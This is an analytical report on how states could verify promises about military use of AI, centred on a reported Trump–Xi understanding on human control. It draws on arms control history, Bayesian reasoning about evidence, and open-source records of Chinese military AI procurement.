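# Verifying whether a state has kept its commitments about how it uses AI

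## What states have promised about using AI

On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use artificial intelligence (AI). A promise of this kind is a use commitment, in which a state agrees not to use AI for a stated purpose, or to use it only under stated conditions. States have decades of practice in arms control tasks such as counting missiles and detecting nuclear tests, but very little in checking how an officer and software share a decision inside a rival's headquarters, which they cannot enter.

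### The Shenzhen understanding

The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three formulations of the agreement from one interview. They use "SI", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The first is that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The second is that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The third is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These formulations cover different conduct despite their similar wording, as a few hypothetical cases show.

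| Conduct | Humans involved in any military decision | No autonomy for major actions | No major launch without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software picks out and strikes a single vehicle, with no person involved | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| A general orders a large campaign, and software then runs it alone | Broken | Probably broken | Kept |
| An officer looks at a machine's plan for a large attack for ten seconds and approves it | Kept, if a glance counts as involvement | Unclear | Kept, if a glance counts as involvement |

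The promise's meaning depends largely on "major" and "involved", which nobody has defined. "Major" could refer to the number of troops or targets, the likely deaths, or the political stakes. A single missile fired at an aircraft carrier would be minor by the first measure but major by the last. "Involved" could describe a commander who weighs the evidence and may refuse, an operator who presses a key to confirm, or even an engineer who wrote the targeting rules months earlier. *США и Китай договорились не допускать автономного применения ИИ в военных операциях*, an article in the Russian magazine Profile, points out that the announcement does not distinguish between a system that chooses its own targets and one in which a person merely confirms the machine's choice. "Military" is also ambiguous. The CIA and China's Ministry of State Security are civilian agencies, so a government could argue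 that the promise does not cover their cyber operations.

The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, by contrast, gives no indication that it dealt with weapons or armed forces. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) relays a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is Xi's view of what the two countries should do, which is weaker than a record of something they agreed. He had already called on both countries to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control" during a state visit to Washington in September, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

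China's Foreign Ministry published the transcript *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 20, 2026* before the first reports of Bessent's interview, so it is not evidence for or against what he said. The ministry's clearest earlier statement on dealings with the United States over AI came in May, when its spokesman said the two presidents had agreed to hold an official dialogue on the subject, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

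VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, wrote in the week after the interview that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Trump's description was vaguer than Bessent's, and in the future tense. He told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had announced what these would look like, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Two months earlier, before the Washington summit, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". As late as 28 November, neither side had explained how the arrangement would work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

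Bessent may still have reported the conversation accurately. He is the lead American official on relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, though he has no authority over the armed forces whose conduct he was describing. What he reported is also close to China's public position. In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, said that all relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control", and objected to "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions". He was responding to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted access to American companies' AI, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. Jiang's "excessively" is as vague as Bessent's "major". The public record supports, at most, an understanding that only the American side has reported and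 that is compatible with China's general position.

After Trump's visit to Beijing earlier in the year, the US and Chinese governments both used the phrase "strategic stability", but the Council on Foreign Relations, in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, found that they meant different things by it. Their accounts of the economic results also differed, with the White House fact sheet naming rare earths as a concern and China's main diplomatic summary leaving them out. A phrase that each side defines differently is a poor basis for accusing either of cheating, because each can keep the promise it believes it made.

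China also has reasons to wonder whether the US will comply. On 30 September, seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgment in military uses of AI, but Congress has passed neither. A command for autonomous warfare is compatible with a rule that people decide on major operations, but a Chinese analyst would have to trust that the US follows such a rule, just as an American analyst has to trust Jiang's statement.

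### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The Shenzhen understanding has one close predecessor, which is firmer on paper. In November 2024, Xi met Joe Biden at the APEC summit in Lima, Peru. The White House stated that the two leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the point.

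The United States and China each put this promise in writing, in matching texts, and its subject was narrow enough to need little interpretation. Nobody has to ask whether using a nuclear weapon is "major". The promise was probably easy to make, because political leaders have every reason to reserve the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves. An army that delegates target selection to software may gain speed in every engagement, but a president who delegated a nuclear launch would gain very little and lose a great deal.

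The 2024 statement included no means of checking compliance. It was unclear at the time whether further talks or action would follow, and official nuclear talks between the two countries had stalled. The first formal US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, were not believed to have touched on nuclear decision-making. A rival might in principle watch silos and submarines, but satellites cannot show how a leader receives a warning and gives an order. The wider promise from Shenzhen is even harder to verify than this narrow one, because it covers many more decisions, made by many more people.

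### Models, weights and who decides

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training. The developer, the company or laboratory that builds the model, processes very large amounts of data on specialised chips to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the output is useful. A model often has many billions of weights. People can copy them like any other file, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model.

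A hosted model runs on machines belonging to its developer or a cloud company. Users send it requests over a network, so the host can log who asked for what. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, and then the only log is one the user chooses to keep. Armed forces can also train their own model, or obtain a private copy of a commercial one under contract and run it on a classified network. A rival can see no more of that use than it can of someone running a downloaded model.

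Two kinds of military system use such models, and most of the argument about human control concerns the difference between them. A decision-support system recommends targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, can select and strike targets without a person's direct participation. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to Profile, the opponents of a new treaty include the United States, Russia and Israel, which usually argue that existing humanitarian law is enough and that strict limits would hold back military development. This stalemate is one reason the promises so far are political statements by leaders rather than treaty commitments.

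In practice the two kinds overlap. Human control means that a person has enough information, time and authority to decide whether to use force, and someone using a decision-support system can lack any of these while still signing every order. An officer may see only a map reference and a confidence score. He may have seconds for each target, or he may know that his superiors expect him to approve whatever the system proposes. Time is under the most pressure. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and so act faster than its adversaries. Without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, he said, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations in wartime. Other militaries have the same incentive, because taking more time to decide gives up some of the advantage for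 which they bought the system.

### Why the promises concern use

A government that fears a rival's AI can try to restrict it at three stages. A training limit restricts how large or capable an AI model anyone may build. A release limit restricts which models developers may make available, and to whom. A use commitment restricts only what a state does with the models it already has.

American policy towards China concentrates on the first stage, but through unilateral controls on hardware rather than an agreed limit. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, remained the most advanced that China could buy under licence, The Straits Times reported. Such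 controls can slow the building of the next model, but they do much less about a capable open-weight model already in circulation, because nobody can recall the copies. A state that has downloaded one can run it inside a military network for years, whatever its developer or its developer's government later decides. A limit on possession comes too late for such models, so only their use can still be restricted.

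Bessent warned of a rapid increase in foreign AI models, "predominantly Chinese", and blamed Chinese models for "any SI-based attack that you see", as quoted by Frudd. The published quotations offer no evidence for this sweeping claim. It also blurs the distinction between Chinese models and the Chinese state. Criminals in any country can use a Chinese open-weight model, so its appearance in an attack does not by itself implicate the Chinese state.

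Politics is also a reason, because neither government wants to give up the technology. Bessent said in the same interview that the United States "must stay ahead", and that the agreement with Xi had nothing to do with competition. Trump has said he would accept "reasonable" regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Under a use commitment, neither side has to close a laboratory or hold back a product. Such a commitment also suits AI better than a ban on possession would, because the same model may both rank targets and summarise maintenance reports. Some of the discussion outside government also focuses on use. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* sets out an American and a Chinese perspective on steps the two countries could take over acceptable uses of AI in national security.

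But commitments about use are hard to check for the same reasons they are easy to sign. Training a very large model takes buildings, electricity and chips, which all leave traces. Using a model for a forbidden purpose may take only a different instruction to a machine already running for permitted purposes.

Monitoring is the collection of information, such as when a satellite photographs a base or a company keeps its server logs. Verification means gathering evidence on compliance, interpreting it, and judging whether a state has kept its promise. Going from monitoring to verification is easy under a treaty that caps missile launchers, because an analyst with a reliable count can compare it with the permitted number. It can be very hard under a commitment about use. Suppose the United States obtained a genuine log showing that a Chinese system had proposed four hundred targets in an hour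 and that an officer had approved every one. The monitoring would have succeeded, but whether the log showed a violation would depend on what the officer knew, how long he looked, whether he could have refused, and whether the operation was major.

### Three promises as test cases

Kinds of evidence differ in what they can reveal, and a method that works well for one promise may be useless for another. Three promises serve as a common test:

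- The human-control promise: neither state will launch a major military operation unless a person has decided to launch it.
- The infrastructure promise: neither state will use AI to run an intrusion into the other's civilian utilities.
- The influence promise: neither state will use AI to run covert propaganda aimed at the other's public.

Only the first has a diplomatic model, the Shenzhen understanding. It keeps the word "major", because any real dispute would have to deal with it, but replaces Bessent's "involved" with a requirement that the decision be taken under human control, in the sense given above. A single keystroke could count as being "involved", so a promise using that word would be almost impossible to break and hardly worth checking.

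The infrastructure and influence promises are hypothetical. Neither the United States nor China has made them in these terms, and nothing in the reports from Shenzhen suggests that the presidents discussed them. They are included here because a promise about "military" decisions may not cover cyber and intelligence operations. Both therefore apply to every part of the state, including civilian agencies.

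In both, "AI-run" means that software chooses and carries out the steps of the operation while a person does little more than set the aim. So a hacker who asks a model to translate a stolen manual has not broken the infrastructure promise. A system that finds its own way into a water company's network breaks that promise even if it damages nothing, because an intruder that stays undetected in a control system can do damage later. The influence promise covers only operations that also conceal who is behind them. A state broadcaster can use AI to write its scripts if it broadcasts under its own name, but a network of invented citizens whose posts a model writes and publishes on a government's behalf breaks the promise.

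In each of the three, something different is hidden from the other side. The target of a major military operation can usually see the operation, but not how the decision behind it was made. The victim of an intrusion can examine the traces it leaves on their machines, but may not know who sent it or how much of the work the software did. Covert propaganda has to reach the public to have any effect, so anyone can collect the posts, but their author remains hidden.

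## What a finding of violation has to prove

To find that a state has broken one of these promises, investigators have to establish four things, which form the links of a chain:

- Act: an attack, an intrusion or a propaganda campaign really took place.
- Function: AI did the part of it that the promise forbids AI to do.
- Responsibility: a particular state was behind it.
- Coverage: the promise applies to what happened.

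The case fails if any link fails, however strong the others are.

Sometimes the alleged act never took place. In the early 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using a toxic weapon, "yellow rain", in Indochina and Afghanistan. *Technology and politics*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists the charge as a strong candidate for such a case, in which analysts inferred a violation from inadequate or misread information.

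An act can also be real even if AI played no forbidden part in it. If hackers break into an electricity company's network and type every command themselves, the intrusion is hostile but doesn't break a promise about AI. Missile inspectors faced a similar problem with physical objects under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles. The banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off, according to Fujimoto and Benz's *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement for AI. A missile with advanced targeting software may look exactly like one without it, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a review of past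 arms control by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

Finding a banned item may not prove that the accused state is responsible for it. In 1990 the United States learned that Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany had SS-23s, Soviet missiles that the INF Treaty had banned. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) recalled that, because none of the three countries was a party to the treaty, the discovery left open whether the Soviet Union had broken it. In a case about AI, a criminal gang running a downloaded model would leave the state's responsibility similarly unclear. A state's own employees may also disobey it. In 1975 it emerged that CIA researchers had hidden samples of biological toxins that President Nixon had ordered destroyed, which SIPRI classes as an unintended violation. International law has rules on when a state is responsible for such people's actions,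 but a rival will also want to know what the leadership intended.

The dispute over the SS-19, another Soviet missile, was entirely about coverage, since nobody doubted that the missile existed or whose it was. The United States held that it was a "heavy missile" restricted by a 1972 agreement, but that was a purely American reading of the term, and the Soviet Union deployed the missile anyway. A CNAS review found that successful arms control required clear lines between permitted and forbidden conduct, and that outright bans on a weapon had usually lasted longer than rules permitting it in some circumstances. All three test promises are rules of the second, less durable kind.

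### An intrusion at a water company

Suppose a water company in eastern China finds that someone used an engineer's account at three in the morning to log in to the computers that control its pumps. In this hypothetical case, Chinese investigators suspect the United States.

The investigators put the probability that the intrusion was deliberate at 0.9 rather than higher, because a contractor's forgotten maintenance program could have left similar traces. If it was deliberate, they put the probability that AI ran it at 0.5. The commands arrived faster than anyone can type, but simple scripts are fast too. If it was both deliberate and run by AI, they put the probability that the US government was behind it at 0.7. The tools resemble some that the investigators have linked to American agencies before, though someone else could have copied them.

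| Link | Probability if the earlier links hold | Probability that all links so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| The intrusion was deliberate | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| AI ran it | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| The United States was behind it | 0.7 | about 0.32 |

The investigators judged each of the three links at least as likely as not, but the chance that all three hold is below one in three. Even with four links at 90% each, the whole case would be only about 66% certain. An official who hears "probably deliberate, possibly AI, probably the Americans" can easily come away more confident than the arithmetic justifies.

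Each probability has to assume that the earlier links hold. The 0.7 is the chance that the United States was behind the intrusion, given that the intrusion was deliberate and run by AI. That chance may differ from the United States' share of intrusions in general. If AI lets criminals mount attacks that used to require a government's skills, the figure should be lower for intrusions run by AI than for those run by people.

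Suppose, though, that 0.7 is right for both kinds. The investigators would then be 63% sure that the United States had broken in, but only 32% sure that it had broken its promise about AI. China could reasonably complain about the break-in, but could not say that the United States had broken its promise. Commitments about use generally have this drawback, because the victim has to prove something about the attacker's methods that it would not need for an ordinary grievance. Further work on those methods would also do the most to strengthen the finding. Certainty that the intrusion was deliberate would raise the 32% only to 35%, whereas evidence that raised the AI figure from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise it to 57%.

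None of this establishes whether the commitment covers the company. If the company also supplies a naval base, the United States may argue that it is not a civilian utility, and forensic work on the pumps cannot settle that argument. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, distinguishes uncertainty about the facts from vagueness in a treaty's language. Assigning coverage a probability of 0.8 and multiplying again would treat a disagreement over meaning as if more evidence could reduce it.

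### How evidence should move a judgement

The investigators should revise their probabilities as evidence arrives, and Bayes' rule tells them by how much. It requires three numbers: the prior, which is the probability of a violation before the new evidence, and the method's detection rate and false alarm rate. Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that the prior is 10%, that the method flags 30% of real violations, and that it also flags 5% of innocent cases. A thousand such cases would divide like this:

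| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| No violation | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

Of the 75 alarms, 30 are genuine, so an alarm raises the probability of a violation from 10% to 40%. The 40% is the detection rate times the prior (0.03), divided by that product plus the false alarm rate times the probability of innocence (0.03 + 0.045). An alarm is strong evidence, because a violator is six times as likely as an innocent state to trigger one. It is still more likely to be false than true, because innocent cases outnumber violations nine to one.

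Silence changes the probability of a violation much less. Seventy of the 925 silent cases are violations, so silence lowers the probability from 10% to about 7.6%. The method misses seven violations in ten, so it is usually silent whether or not the state is cheating. A government that relied on it could not honestly announce that its rival was complying. If the detection rate were 90%, the same silence would lower the probability to about 1.2%, so the value of a clean record depends on how likely the method was to detect a violation.

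Repeated checks help only if they are independent. Five independent checks by the weak method that found nothing would lower the probability of a violation to about 2.4%, but repeated passes by a satellite that cannot see inside a headquarters all have the same blind spot. Likewise, a second, independent alarm would raise the probability from 40% to 80%, but two agencies reading the same intercepted message have only one piece of evidence.

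The history of nuclear inspections shows the risk of treating a lack of detected violations as proof of compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency originally concentrated on the facilities that states had declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that this system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections. Inspectors could do their work properly at every declared site and still learn almost nothing about the secret ones. Governments then greatly strengthened the system, and Baker counts no known major failures under the strongest version, although that count would not include a violation that nobody discovered.

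Some American critics of arms control made the opposite mistake and treated a lack of evidence as grounds for suspicion. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* quotes their maxim: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." As SIPRI points out, the statement is true by definition. It would be equally true of a state that had hidden nothing. The suspicion behind it also conflicts with Bayes' rule. If a method flags violators more often than innocent states, finding nothing must lower the probability of cheating, if only slightly.

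Two competent analysts can also disagree about the same alarm. With the rates above, someone who initially thought a violation 1% likely should end at about 6%, while someone who began at 50% should end at about 86%. O'Neill argues that neither is necessarily prejudiced, because a prior can reflect real experience of the other side's aims and political culture. So the United States and China may still disagree after exchanging evidence that both accept as genuine.

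O'Neill also shows that a better method can leave a government less certain after an alarm. Suppose the detection rate doubles to 60%, and the rival, knowing this, becomes much less likely to cheat, so the prior probability of a violation falls from 10% to 2%. The probability of a violation given an alarm then falls from 40% to 20%. The better method has deterred the rival, and most of the remaining alarms are false. Ambiguous results are therefore not in themselves a sign of bad verification.

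The detection rate alone is a poor measure of a method's quality. In 1979 the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, described a scale on which intelligence agencies called a 90% chance of detection "high confidence" and a 10% to 50% chance "low". O'Neill objects that an agency could reach a 100% detection rate by alleging a violation on any evidence, however weak, and that its false alarms would then destroy the treaty.

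Seismologists can calculate the chance of detecting a nuclear explosion of a given size from the strength of the signal, the background noise and the distance to each station. Nobody has a comparable calculation for whether an officer or a program made a decision. Any rates a government assigns to its sources on military AI will rest largely on judgement, so it should test how much its conclusion changes when those rates change.

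### How sure is sure enough

The best-known answer in arms control comes from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the US-Soviet negotiations over long-range nuclear weapons that began under Nixon. His instructions to the American delegation used the phrase "adequately verifiable". Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, this meant that US intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk in time for the United States to respond effectively. The standard allowed for small violations going undetected.

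Brown defended it to the Senate as a "double bind". Cheating small enough to hide would gain the Soviet Union too little to be worth the political risk, and cheating large enough to matter would come to light in time. The argument relied on the size of the arsenals. Each side had so many weapons that only an enormous secret programme could change the balance, and a programme that large is hard to hide.

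The public was likely to find this less comforting than the experts did. SIPRI describes one proposal for a ban on producing nuclear explosives, under which monitoring would count as adequate if it could catch secret production equal to a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. A state cheating at that rate could make a hundredth of the stockpile each year, enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown himself said that a president who called this adequate would probably end up on the front page of the New York Times.

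The Reagan administration changed the verification standard from "adequate" to "effective". *The Verification Issue*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, called this a more stringent test that emphasised on-site inspection. SIPRI thought the change was little more than a symbolic break with earlier presidents, and the later defence of the INF Treaty largely supports this view. In a December 1987 speech preserved with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988), Paul Nitze, Reagan's special adviser on arms control, said the standard's aim was to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond. Carter's officials had meant almost exactly the same thing by "adequate".

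Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might hide some missiles. But it could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing, and without testing, training and maintenance the missiles would give it no significant capability. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors such access to its own territory.

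This reasoning works badly for the human-control promise. Cheating on missile limits becomes dangerous when it involves many missiles, which also makes it easier to see. But a rival can't tell from the size of a military operation whether a general or a program decided to launch it.

The other side is also unlikely to detect a violation "in time". Nitze's hidden missiles would have needed a long period of testing and training before they were useful, and the other side could have used that period to respond. Under the human-control promise, a state may build and rehearse a system that can launch an operation on its own, and it breaks the promise only when the system does so. By the time anyone establishes that no person made the decision, the war may already have started. A wider promise could forbid the preparations as well, but a state could pass an inspection and install different software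 once the inspectors had left, which CNAS considers far easier than building more missiles.

It is also unclear what "militarily significant" would mean. An offensive launched by a machine need not be stronger than the same offensive launched by a general. The rival fears a war that nobody chose, and a single violation is enough to start one. This favours what SIPRI calls the legalistic view, in which every breach matters, however small. But SIPRI warns that this view requires closer and more sensitive monitoring, which inevitably produces more false alarms.

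The SALT standard suits the infrastructure promise better. A water company that finds an intruder before the intruder does any damage can still respond in time by shutting it out.

A court would apply a different test. In a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and in most civil cases the claimant has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. Neither the 32% case at the water company nor a single 40% alarm would meet even the civil standard. American officials who treated arms control treaties like contracts often left out these standards of proof. SIPRI observes that they insisted on the letter of the agreement while presuming that the Soviet Union would probably cheat.

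A political accusation has no fixed threshold of proof. O'Neill argues that the threshold depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. If wrongly accusing an innocent state would do three times as much harm as letting a violation pass, a government should accuse only when it is more than 75% sure. If the harms are reversed, the threshold falls to 25%. An alarm that leaves two governments 40% sure of a violation could therefore justify an accusation by one and silence from the other, because they weigh the harms differently. A government that sees little value in the agreement will be quicker to accuse, because it has less to lose if the agreement collapses.

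The accuser may also hold evidence that it cannot show. When the United States complained that the Soviet Union was encrypting the data its missiles transmitted during tests, Soviet officials reportedly asked which data the Americans needed. The American delegation was reluctant to answer fully, SIPRI explains, because that would have exposed how the United States collected and analysed the signals. A president can act on such evidence, but allies and the public have to take it on trust.

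They may have good reason to hesitate. During the SALT negotiations, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, pressed intelligence analysts for figures that would help him bargain, according to accounts that SIPRI cites. A former member of his staff described the task as falsifying national estimates.

How sure a government must be before it responds to a suspected violation also affects whether other states are deterred from cheating. Some analysts of nuclear testing wanted a 90% chance of catching a secret explosion, while others thought 30% would be enough to deter a potential cheat. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* recalls the American strategist Fred Iklé's 1961 argument that the risk of discovery alone would not deter a violator. The violator also had to fear losing more from the victim's reaction than it gained by cheating, and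 Iklé expected democracies to find it politically difficult to react. If neither Washington nor Beijing would act on a finding it held with 40% confidence, a method that rarely produces greater confidence will not deter either of them.

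## What intelligence services can see from outside

A government can start checking a rival's promise with whatever it can collect without the rival's help. Arms control treaties use the term national technical means for a state's own ways of watching another, chiefly satellites and equipment that intercepts signals. The term dates from May 1972, when Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the two SALT I agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement capped launchers for long-range missiles. Neither provided for inspections on either side's territory. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a history drawn from declassified documents, the term was a euphemism, because neither government publicly discussed its spy satellites.

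The ABM Treaty and *SALT I* (1972) contain the same three rules. Each side would check compliance with its own national technical means, in a manner consistent with international law. Neither would interfere with the other's means, and neither would use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification", although *SALT I* did not require either side to change its existing construction practices. The physicists Garwin and Sagdeev credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent of openly accepting such monitoring and banning interference with it.

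Rules against deliberate concealment, such as a ban on camouflage nets over missile silos, would do little to help verify a promise about AI. When an officer uses a program to help make a decision inside an ordinary building, outside observers can't see it, even though no one has hidden it.

National technical means include neither spying by human agents nor open-source research, which uses public material such as tender notices and military journals. Governments have argued over where national technical means end and espionage begins. *Unfinished Business*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes this dispute in the 1994–1996 talks on banning all nuclear tests. The United States wanted to be able to use any kind of data to support an inspection request. Russia would accept data like those from the planned international monitoring system, but not intercepted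 communications or reports from human agents, which it called espionage. China opposed national technical means altogether as "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective", and claimed to have been a victim of false American intelligence. The final text allowed national technical means if they were consistent with generally recognised principles of international law, a phrase that negotiators understood to exclude espionage.

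Breaking into a rival's computer network is hard to classify as either technical monitoring or spying. It is technical and needs no cooperation from the target, but the intruder reads secret documents as a spy would. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts human, cyber and signals intelligence in a single category. The classification may not matter to a president deciding what to believe, but it matters to a diplomat who wants to make a formal complaint, because China already has a stock objection to any American charge based on intercepts or stolen files.

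Published proposals for applying national technical means to AI mostly concern how states build it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists satellite images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial records, all as ways to find forbidden data centres or training runs. A state could use a finished model for a forbidden task without changing anything these methods observe.

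### Speed and movement

Satellites can photograph drones on an airfield, new antennas at a headquarters, or a test range after a trial. Interception can show which units are exchanging messages, how many they send, and sometimes what the messages contain. A service that watches a rival's forces exercise for years can learn which manoeuvres they practise and how quickly they carry them out. All of this is evidence of what the forces did, but whether the state kept its promise of human control depends on how they decided to do it.

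American officials met a version of this problem in 1969, when they considered a ban on testing missiles that release several warheads. American spy satellites also released several objects, the capsules that carried their film back to Earth. Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the satellites, reported that his staff had tried to define the difference between the two. They had considered the time and place of release, the drag, the weight and the propulsion, and he concluded that none was distinctive enough for a verifiable ban. Another NRO officer warned that if a change in the number of capsules became grounds for a complaint, Moscow would complain at the first launch of the HEXAGON satellite, which carried four. The Space Review found that NRO officials also worried that the negotiators were too optimistic about what satellites could do.

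Allen's capsules and warheads tended to slow down differently in the atmosphere, but an attack ordered by a general can be physically identical to one ordered by a program, as some hypothetical observations illustrate.

| What an observer sees | If a person decided | If software decided |
|---|---|---|
| A large counter-attack begins forty seconds after a missile strike | The commander approved the plan last week and gave the order at once | A program matched the strike to a stored plan and sent the orders |
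| Sixty drones change course together | An operator redirected the whole group with one command | The drones' software chose a new target |
| Drones go on attacking after jamming cuts their radio link | They are working through targets that an officer assigned before take-off | They are choosing targets as they find them |

Chinese research makes the cases in the second and third rows realistic. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has asked suppliers for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once across more than 200 miles. Chinese military researchers also want models small enough to run on the drone itself, so that it can keep working if it loses its connection. If a drone sends and receives nothing, an eavesdropper has no signals to intercept, whether a person or the AI chose the target.

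The speed of a counter-attack gives some evidence of whether software launched it alone, but less than it may seem. Suppose an analyst thinks it 10% likely that a rival is violating its commitments by letting software launch large counter-attacks alone. Suppose also that software would respond within a minute in 90% of cases, and a commander with a prepared plan would do so in 60%. A response within a minute would then raise the probability of a violation only to about 14%. A slower response would lower it to about 3%, but a state hiding a violation could programme a delay.

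Response speed becomes weaker evidence as human staffs get faster. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed in 2025 that their system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task that would take a conventional planning team 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. If commanders with such tools also responded within a minute 90% of the time, a fast response would not change the analyst's 10% estimate.

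The tempo of a long campaign is more useful to an analyst than a single response, because people can review only so many strikes in a given time. If a headquarters orders 600 strikes in an hour and only 20 officers there may approve them, each officer has an average of two minutes per strike, which would be good evidence of shallow review. But the analyst needs another source for the number of officers, and the calculation fails if the officers approved a list of targets the day before. The calculation also measures decisions about individual targets, whereas the human-control promise covers only the decision to launch the operation.

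### The open record on Chinese military AI

Much of what the public knows about Chinese military AI comes from the PLA's purchasing notices. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has studied them repeatedly. In *Harnessed Lightning*, CSET identified 343 AI-related contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, and judged from them that the PLA was spending roughly as much on AI as the US military.

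A later study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), examined 2,857 contract award notices from 2023 and 2024 and found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each on average. China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year, so the notices probably cover only part of a larger activity, though the activity may simply be small. The collection contains no classified purchases, and some notices from early 2023 are missing. Between May and December, when the records are fuller, the number of notices rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024.

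Requests to suppliers give more detail than awards, because the buyer has to describe what it wants. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) assembled more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. They used keywords and a language model to find and translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves. The PLA wanted software to predict political unrest from news and social media, find submarines from sonar data, and recommend decisions to commanders. One request was for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would draw on material in at least ten languages. That request is relevant to the influence promise, although other requests sought deepfake equipment for use inside China, in Tibet.

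The requests and award notices are good evidence of interest and purchase, respectively, but neither shows that a supplier delivered something that worked or that any unit adopted it. Probasco and colleagues did not measure adoption. They think many of the purchases were experiments, since the budgets were small and the deadlines were often only three to six months away. The newest notices date from December 2024, almost two years before the Shenzhen meeting, so the PLA has probably finished or abandoned most of those projects. The study does not cite individual documents, because the requests are sensitive and no longer online. This makes it harder for a neutral government to check the American reading of them.

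Reporting on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, gives slightly more direct evidence of use. In October 2025 Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Its account, carried by The Jerusalem Post, described a dozen PLA tenders from that year that referred to DeepSeek's models, and only one that referred to Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. Two dozen tenders and patents concerned drones that could recognise and follow targets, or fly in formation, with little human intervention. The state arms company Norinco had also unveiled a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's technology and could carry out combat-support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the documents existed.

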